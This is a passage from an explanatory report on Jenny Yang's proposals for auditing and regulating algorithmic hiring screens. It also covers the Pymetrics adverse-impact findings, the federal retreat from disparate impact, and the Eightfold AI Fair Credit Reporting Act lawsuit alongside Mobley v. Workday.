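Across all jobs, Pymetrics recommended 52.5 percent of Black applicants and 58.3 percent of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which is above the four-fifths threshold of 0.8. When the researchers examined each position separately, 10.6 percent of those with enough data showed adverse impact against Black applicants. These positions received about 26 percent of all applications from Black applicants. Pooling the jobs had obscured the problem because a high ratio in one job can offset a low ratio in another.

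Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), a summary by the same researchers, overstates the findings when it says that the tools "increase racial bias", because the study had no comparison group that employers had screened in another way. Harver, which owns Pymetrics, did not respond to a request for comment from Fortune (2026).

Yang had also warned that people who do not fit a standard profile could become "virtually unemployable". Among people who applied for ten positions screened by Pymetrics, 4 percent received no recommendation, more than would be expected if the decisions were independent. The researchers then ran 939 applicants through 495 of the company's models, and every applicant received recommendations from at least 52 of them. Nobody was literally unemployable, but applicants would need about 25 applications, instead of 10, to bring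 the risk of being rejected every time below one in a thousand.

None of these studies compared software with a paper test for the same job, so they neither confirm nor refute Lander's exact claim. They do show that a screen can produce the disparities Yang feared even when its seller tries to prevent them, as Pymetrics did.

### New guidelines and outside auditors

Yang wanted the government to update the Uniform Guidelines. A new version could clarify that validation requires more than correlation and explain how to validate software that keeps changing as it learns. In a report, Democrats on the House Education and Workforce Committee also called the guidelines overdue for an update. By late 2026, however, the EEOC was planning to rescind its interpretive parts of the guidelines. This also weakens Lander's position, since she relied on the guidelines to control the new tools.

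Yang also proposed testing a screen by comparing the workers it accepted with workers who were hired on minimum qualifications alone and took the assessment afterward. If low scorers do the job equally well, the screen is not measuring what the job requires. Without such a test, an employer usually sees only the performance of people the screen accepted, and never learns whether it rejected good workers.

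Her larger proposal was a system of independent auditors who would examine a hiring screen's code, training data and results without making trade secrets public. The EEOC could set standards for the auditors' qualifications and independence, and the government would specify which records companies had to keep. Yang compared this to the financial audits that public companies must obtain under Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rules.

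She also compared auditors of hiring software to the credit-rating agencies that, before the 2008 crisis, gave high ratings to risky products whose issuers were paying them. An auditor who depends on a software vendor for business has a similar reason to be generous. Publishing the data would not be enough either. An SEC rule had let rival agencies see the data behind a rating and issue their own ratings, but by 2020 none appeared to have done so.

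Pymetrics is a useful test of the idea. It funded a study in which outside researchers inspected seven of its models and confirmed that the company constrained them during training to avoid adverse impact. Bommasani and colleagues later found adverse impact among real applicants. Both findings can be true because a model that treats groups equally in training may not do so with actual applicants. An auditor would therefore have to check the results for each job after employers start using the screen.

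New York City's Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. According to Bommasani and colleagues, research has found that the law has had limited effect because employers can decide whether it covers them. If an employer has no audit, an outsider cannot easily tell whether it is breaking the law or has concluded that the law does not apply.

The city's guidance also lets a vendor give auditors data pooled from several employers and does not address differences between positions. Pymetrics would have passed the four-fifths test on its pooled data. An audit of selection rates also does not test whether the screen measures anything the job requires, which is Yang's central question. New York's experience supports her call for detailed standards but suggests that they achieve little if employers can opt out.

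Auditors need to know applicants' race and sex, which many people prefer not to disclose. About 60 percent of the applicants in the Pymetrics data had not reported their race. The law review article *Algorithmic Bias and Accountability* describes this as a dilemma for applicants, who must give up some privacy and let others keep their data if they want anyone to check for bias.

### A workers' bill of rights

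Audits can reveal a pattern across thousands of people, but they do not tell one rejected applicant what happened. Yang therefore proposed a "Workers' Bill of Rights for Algorithmic Decisions", modeled partly on the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), the federal law that gives people rights over reports used to judge them for credit, insurance or jobs. It had four parts:

- Notice and consent: employers would tell people when and how they use an algorithm and obtain written consent.
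- Explanation: employers would give the reasons for a decision in terms a reasonable worker could understand, including the main variables and what the software inferred from them.
- Redress: people could see their data, correct errors, question a decision and, where appropriate, have a person review it.
- Accountability: employers and vendors would both answer for discrimination, keep records and open their systems to outside review.

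Notice would let people object before a screen harms them. At the hearing, Yang gave the example of an applicant with an accent who expects the software to transcribe their speech wrongly. Consent is weaker protection, and Yang acknowledged that workers often have no choice but to agree.

The right to an explanation affects which software an employer can use. Yang wanted employers to prefer models they can explain, even if those models predict less accurately, and suggested using fewer data points. A less accurate model may reject more people who could do the job. But an employer that does not know what a model measures will struggle to show that the model is job-related, and nobody may notice that it is using zip code as a proxy for race. Her preference is easiest to defend where the loss of accuracy is small.

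States had begun to grant parts of this list by the time she testified. Illinois had passed the first law requiring employers to tell applicants when video interviews use artificial intelligence. California's Consumer Privacy Act, in effect from January 2020, let consumers see and delete personal information that businesses had collected. The California law covers part of what Yang meant by redress but does not provide human review of a hiring decision.

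### Workers already on the job

Yang raised similar concerns about software that manages people after they are hired. At Amazon warehouses, automated tracking of "time off-task" could lead to warnings or dismissal, and pregnant workers had sued after losing their jobs over extra bathroom breaks. She feared that constant tracking would also discourage workers from meeting to discuss discrimination. Customer ratings can bring customers' prejudices into decisions about pay and dismissal. As a sign of such prejudice, she cited a study of more than 1,000 taxi trips in which passengers tipped Black drivers about a third less than white drivers. Independent contractors, including many people who work through apps, have little federal protection. Title VII does not cover them, and Section 1981, an older civil rights law that does, prohibits only intentional discrimination by race or ethnicity. Lander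 replied that employees misclassified as contractors keep their rights, but Yang wanted the law to protect actual contractors as well.

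## Private practice since 2025 and the Eightfold lawsuit

Yang returned to private practice in March 2025 as a partner in the Washington office of Outten & Golden, where she again represented workers in class actions, as she had at Cohen Milstein. Meanwhile, the government was abandoning methods she had used in office. President Trump had revoked the order behind the OFCCP's audits in January, and in April he moved against the use of disparate impact.

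### The federal retreat from disparate impact

On April 23, 2025, Trump signed an order directing the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact to enforce civil rights laws, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. Trump argued in the order that the doctrine presumes discrimination wherever groups get different results, and therefore pushes employers to balance their workforces by race to avoid lawsuits. In September 2025 the EEOC told its staff to close pending charges that rested on disparate impact alone. The workers could still sue, but they lost the help of an agency that could investigate and demand an employer's records.

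In June 2026, the Justice Department issued a legal opinion against the EEOC's use of the doctrine. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* that the attorneys general of 14 states responded with joint guidance on September 17. They said disparate impact claims are valid under both federal and state law, and cited recent decisions that had allowed such claims against screening software to proceed.

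The retreat matters a great deal for that software because a program can exclude one group without anyone intending it. Before the *Dukes* ruling, Yang had doubted that government agencies could replace private class actions. Now private lawyers instead had to make up for the agencies. In 2026 she was also publicly defending the EEO-1 reports. The best-known lawsuit she has worked on since leaving government does not use disparate impact.

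### What the plaintiffs allege

Erin Kistler has a computer science degree and about 19 years of experience in product and project management. In December 2025 she applied for two senior product manager jobs at PayPal. The web address of the application included the name Eightfold AI, a company that sells software that ranks job applicants. She did not get an interview, and she says her applications to other employers that used the same software were also unsuccessful.

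On January 20, 2026, Kistler and another applicant, Sruti Bhaumik, sued Eightfold in a California state court on behalf of themselves and others like them. Yang is one of eight lawyers listed on the *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act* from Outten & Golden and the nonprofit law firm Towards Justice.

The complaint alleges that Eightfold builds a profile of each applicant from the application, the employer's records and outside sources, then gives the employer a "Match Score" from 0 to 5, in steps of half a point. Drawing on a post by one of Eightfold's engineers, it describes the calculation roughly as follows:

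1. A language model compares the job description with the applicant's résumé and looks for similar work, even under different job titles.
2. The software calculates more specific measures, such as how many of the required skills the applicant has, what job titles the applicant is likely to hold in future, and how closely the applicant resembles high performers in the same job.
3. A model trained on tens of millions of past pairings of candidates and jobs combines these measures into a prediction of "likelihood of success".

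Recruiters can then sort applicants by score. The plaintiffs say employers typically look only at the highest-scoring applicants and often discard the rest before anyone reads their applications.

According to Eightfold's marketing, as quoted in the complaint, the score learns from outcomes such as who got interviews, offers or jobs. "Success" here therefore reflects what employers decided rather than how well anyone did the job, so the score could repeat the biases of past hiring, as Yang had warned in 2020. The plaintiffs do not ask the court to decide whether it does.

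The allegations about data vary in strength. According to the complaint, Eightfold's privacy policy says the company takes professional information from LinkedIn, GitHub and Stack Overflow, and infers people's attitudes, intelligence and aptitudes. The plaintiffs also allege "upon information and belief", meaning they think it is true but cannot yet prove it, that Eightfold used Kistler's social media profiles, location, device activity and cookies to evaluate her.

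They say that nobody told Kistler about a report, showed it to her or let her correct it. "I think I deserve to know what's being collected about me," she said, as quoted by the National Law Review.

Eightfold denies the allegations. It says its platform uses data that candidates intentionally share or that its customers provide, and that candidates can view and correct errors, according to HR Brew's *AI-powered hiring platform Eightfold AI faces lawsuit over hiring data* (2026). If the case goes ahead, the company's records should show where the data came from and what applicants could see.

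### How the Fair Credit Reporting Act works

Congress passed the FCRA in 1970, when companies were compiling files on people's private lives and selling them to lenders, insurers and employers. Senator William Proxmire, who introduced the bill, described one company whose files on 45 million people included notes on drinking, marital trouble and adultery, collected largely from neighbors. Computers were already a concern, and the complaint quotes a warning from the debate that people could become "blips" in "a stolid and unthinking machine".

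The law allows such reports but sets conditions on their use. For an ordinary background check, it works like this:

1. The employer tells the applicant in a separate document that it will obtain a report, and gets the applicant's authorization.
2. The employer certifies to the reporting company that it has done so, that it will follow the rules on disputes, and that it will not use the report to violate equal opportunity laws.
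3. The reporting company follows reasonable procedures to make the report as accurate as possible.
4. Before rejecting the applicant because of the report, the employer provides a copy and a description of the applicant's rights.
5. The applicant can ask the reporting company for the information in the file and its sources. If the applicant disputes something, the company must investigate and correct any error.

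If a background check confuses an applicant with someone who has the same name and a criminal conviction, the fourth step gives the applicant a chance to point out the mistake while the job is still open.

In 2020, Yang called for new legislation to create a workers' bill of rights, with similar rights to notice, consent and correction. The plaintiffs in the lawsuit argue that applicants already have many of these rights when an outside company scores them. Her proposal would still go further by also covering software that an employer builds and runs itself.

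### The legal argument and its weak points

The plaintiffs' argument has four parts:

1. Eightfold assembles or evaluates information about applicants.
2. It does this to supply the results to employers, who use them in hiring.
3. The results are therefore consumer reports, the law's term for the reports it covers, and Eightfold is a consumer reporting agency.
4. The duties of disclosure, authorization, access and correction therefore apply.

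Software that ranks people evaluates information about them in the everyday sense of the word, but it is hard to decide whether the employer or the software's maker does the evaluating. If an employer sorts applicants in a spreadsheet, nobody would call the spreadsheet's maker a reporting agency. Eightfold relies on this distinction in its July 2026 brief, arguing that the law "does not cover every party or software that touches consumer information", according to MLex's *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case* (2026). In TechTarget's *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit* (2026), the lawyer Jon Polenberg similarly argues that the law regulates whoever runs the reporting, and that a software developer only builds the tool.

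In 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency that administers the FCRA, said in guidance that a developer could be assembling or evaluating information if the scores it gave an employer drew on data from elsewhere, such as other customers or public sources. Collecting people's data to train a scoring algorithm could also count. This closely matches what the plaintiffs say Eightfold does.

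The Trump administration withdrew the guidance in May 2025, as FindLaw reports, eight months before the lawsuit. The plaintiffs therefore lost a useful authority, but the withdrawal did not change the law. *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026), a review by Epstein Becker Green, a law firm that advises employers, says the case will depend on how the court reads the statute. The judge can still adopt the bureau's reasoning if she finds it convincing.

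The case could therefore depend largely on where the data came from. If Eightfold adds facts from LinkedIn to an applicant's file, its work looks like a background check. If it only compares the submitted résumé with the job description, it looks more like a software tool that the employer rents. Training data falls between the two, because information about other people's careers affects the applicant's score but doesn't appear in the applicant's file.

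The plaintiffs must also show that Eightfold supplies reports to third parties. The company says it makes software that employers build into their own personnel systems for internal use, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026). On this view, PayPal evaluates its own applicants and receives no report from Eightfold. ZwillGen's *Plaintiffs Allege AI Hiring Tools Violate FCRA* (2026) raises the same difficulty, comparing the tool to scoring software that an employer might run internally.

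The plaintiffs' best reply is that Eightfold keeps applicants' data. They say its privacy policy lets it retain an applicant's information and use it later to evaluate the same person for other jobs, or to evaluate other people. An employer's internal tool would not need to do this. If the allegation is true, Eightfold keeps a file on the applicant after any one employer has made its decision, much as a credit bureau does.

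Even then, the score is a consumer report only if it bears on a person's credit or on "character, general reputation, personal characteristics, or mode of living". Eightfold argues that the Match Score is not a consumer report, and its own documents describe the score as a comparison between a candidate and a particular job, not a stand-alone rating of the candidate. That point is fair for an item such as knowledge of a programming language, but less persuasive for labels such as "team player" and "introvert", which the software also gives to applicants, according to Akin's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026).

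The National Law Review points to an exemption that might help Eightfold. The law does not cover a report that contains only information about "transactions or experiences between the consumer and the person making the report". For example, a former boss who describes an employee's work to a new employer is passing on direct experience. Eightfold might argue that the information applicants enter on its platform is also direct experience. The exemption fits poorly with facts taken from LinkedIn or predictions about someone's future job titles.

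If the plaintiffs win all these points, the duties mostly follow from the text of the law. But many of those duties fall on employers, and the plaintiffs sued only Eightfold. They say Eightfold failed to obtain the required certifications and to supply the summary of applicants' rights. Their evidence about certification is indirect. Kistler received no notice from PayPal, so they infer that Eightfold never made PayPal promise to give one.

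Errors would also be harder to correct than in a background check. An applicant can prove that a degree is missing from the file, but not that a score of 2.5 should have been 4. If a low ranking counts as a decision against the applicant, as the plaintiffs argue, the employer would have to send the applicant a copy of the report before acting on it. For a job with 1,000 applicants, an employer might have to send hundreds of reports and wait for replies before making its shortlist. Software could send them, but the delay would make automated ranking less attractive.

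### The money and the case so far

The FCRA provides damages of $100 to $1,000 for each willful violation, even if the applicant cannot prove a financial loss. A class of 100,000 people with one violation each could receive $10 million to $100 million, before any punitive damages.

These damages are available only for willful violations. In *Safeco v. Burr* (2007), the Supreme Court held that a company does not willfully break this law if it follows a reasonable reading of it, even a mistaken one. Eightfold could lose the argument over what the law covers and still avoid these damages, because no court had clearly settled whether the law covers software like its own. The plaintiffs can answer that the bureau warned the industry in 2024, and Eightfold can reply that the bureau later withdrew the warning.

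Eightfold moved the case to the federal court for the Northern District of California on March 2, 2026, according to AI CERTs (2026). It asked the court to dismiss the case on April 20, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers heard arguments on August 4. She had not ruled when Epstein Becker Green published its review, around September. When deciding such a motion, a judge assumes the plaintiffs' factual claims are true and decides whether they would then have a legal case. A ruling for the plaintiffs would let them demand Eightfold's records, but it would not establish that the company collected the data they describe.

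### The contrast with *Mobley v. Workday*

In *Mobley v. Workday*, a case in which Yang has no known role, the plaintiffs sued under discrimination law in February 2023, alleging that Workday's hiring software screens out applicants because of race, age and disability. In July 2024 the court allowed them to pursue Workday itself, on the theory that it acts as an agent of the employers that use its software.

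In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin gave preliminary approval for applicants over 40 to join a nationwide age-discrimination claim against Workday. She reasoned that Workday's system had processed all of them, so the same evidence could show whether it put older people at a disadvantage, however much weight each employer gave its recommendations. Software can supply the common practice that the Supreme Court could not find in *Dukes*. Workday can still argue that the applicants' situations differ too much for a collective claim once both sides have exchanged evidence.

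On June 22, 2026, Lin rejected most of Workday's latest attempt to end the case. She held that California's discrimination law might cover applicants for jobs in other states because Workday allegedly designs and operates its tools from California (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, 2026, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*). She also let one plaintiff argue that the software treats employment gaps as a sign of disability, since people on medical leave have such gaps. Yang had given Congress a similar example.

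More than three years after the case began, the parties are still disputing evidence. In May 2026 a magistrate judge ruled that attorney-client privilege may protect bias tests that Workday ran at its lawyers' direction, but not the underlying facts about how the tools perform. Federal contractors had claimed the same privilege when Yang's OFCCP asked for their pay analyses.

The Eightfold plaintiffs do not need bias tests or pass rates for each group. Even if the score treated every group identically, Eightfold would violate the FCRA if the score counted as a consumer report and the company ignored the required procedures. A victory would therefore not show that the score discriminates or force Eightfold to prove that the score measures what a job requires.

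A victory could still help people discover discrimination. Kyle Behm learned the result of his personality test only through a friend at Kroger. If the FCRA covered a test like his, the employer would have had to show him the report before turning him down. One person's report doesn't show how other applicants fared, but lawyers could collect many reports and look for a pattern. They would have to account for the fact that people who seek out a lawyer are not a random sample of applicants.

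If the court's decision depended on Eightfold's use of outside data, the company might also be able to avoid the law by scoring only what applicants and employers provide. Applicants would gain some privacy, but a rejected applicant might know no more than before. State notice laws do not depend on the data's source. Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to tell applicants when they use AI in hiring decisions.
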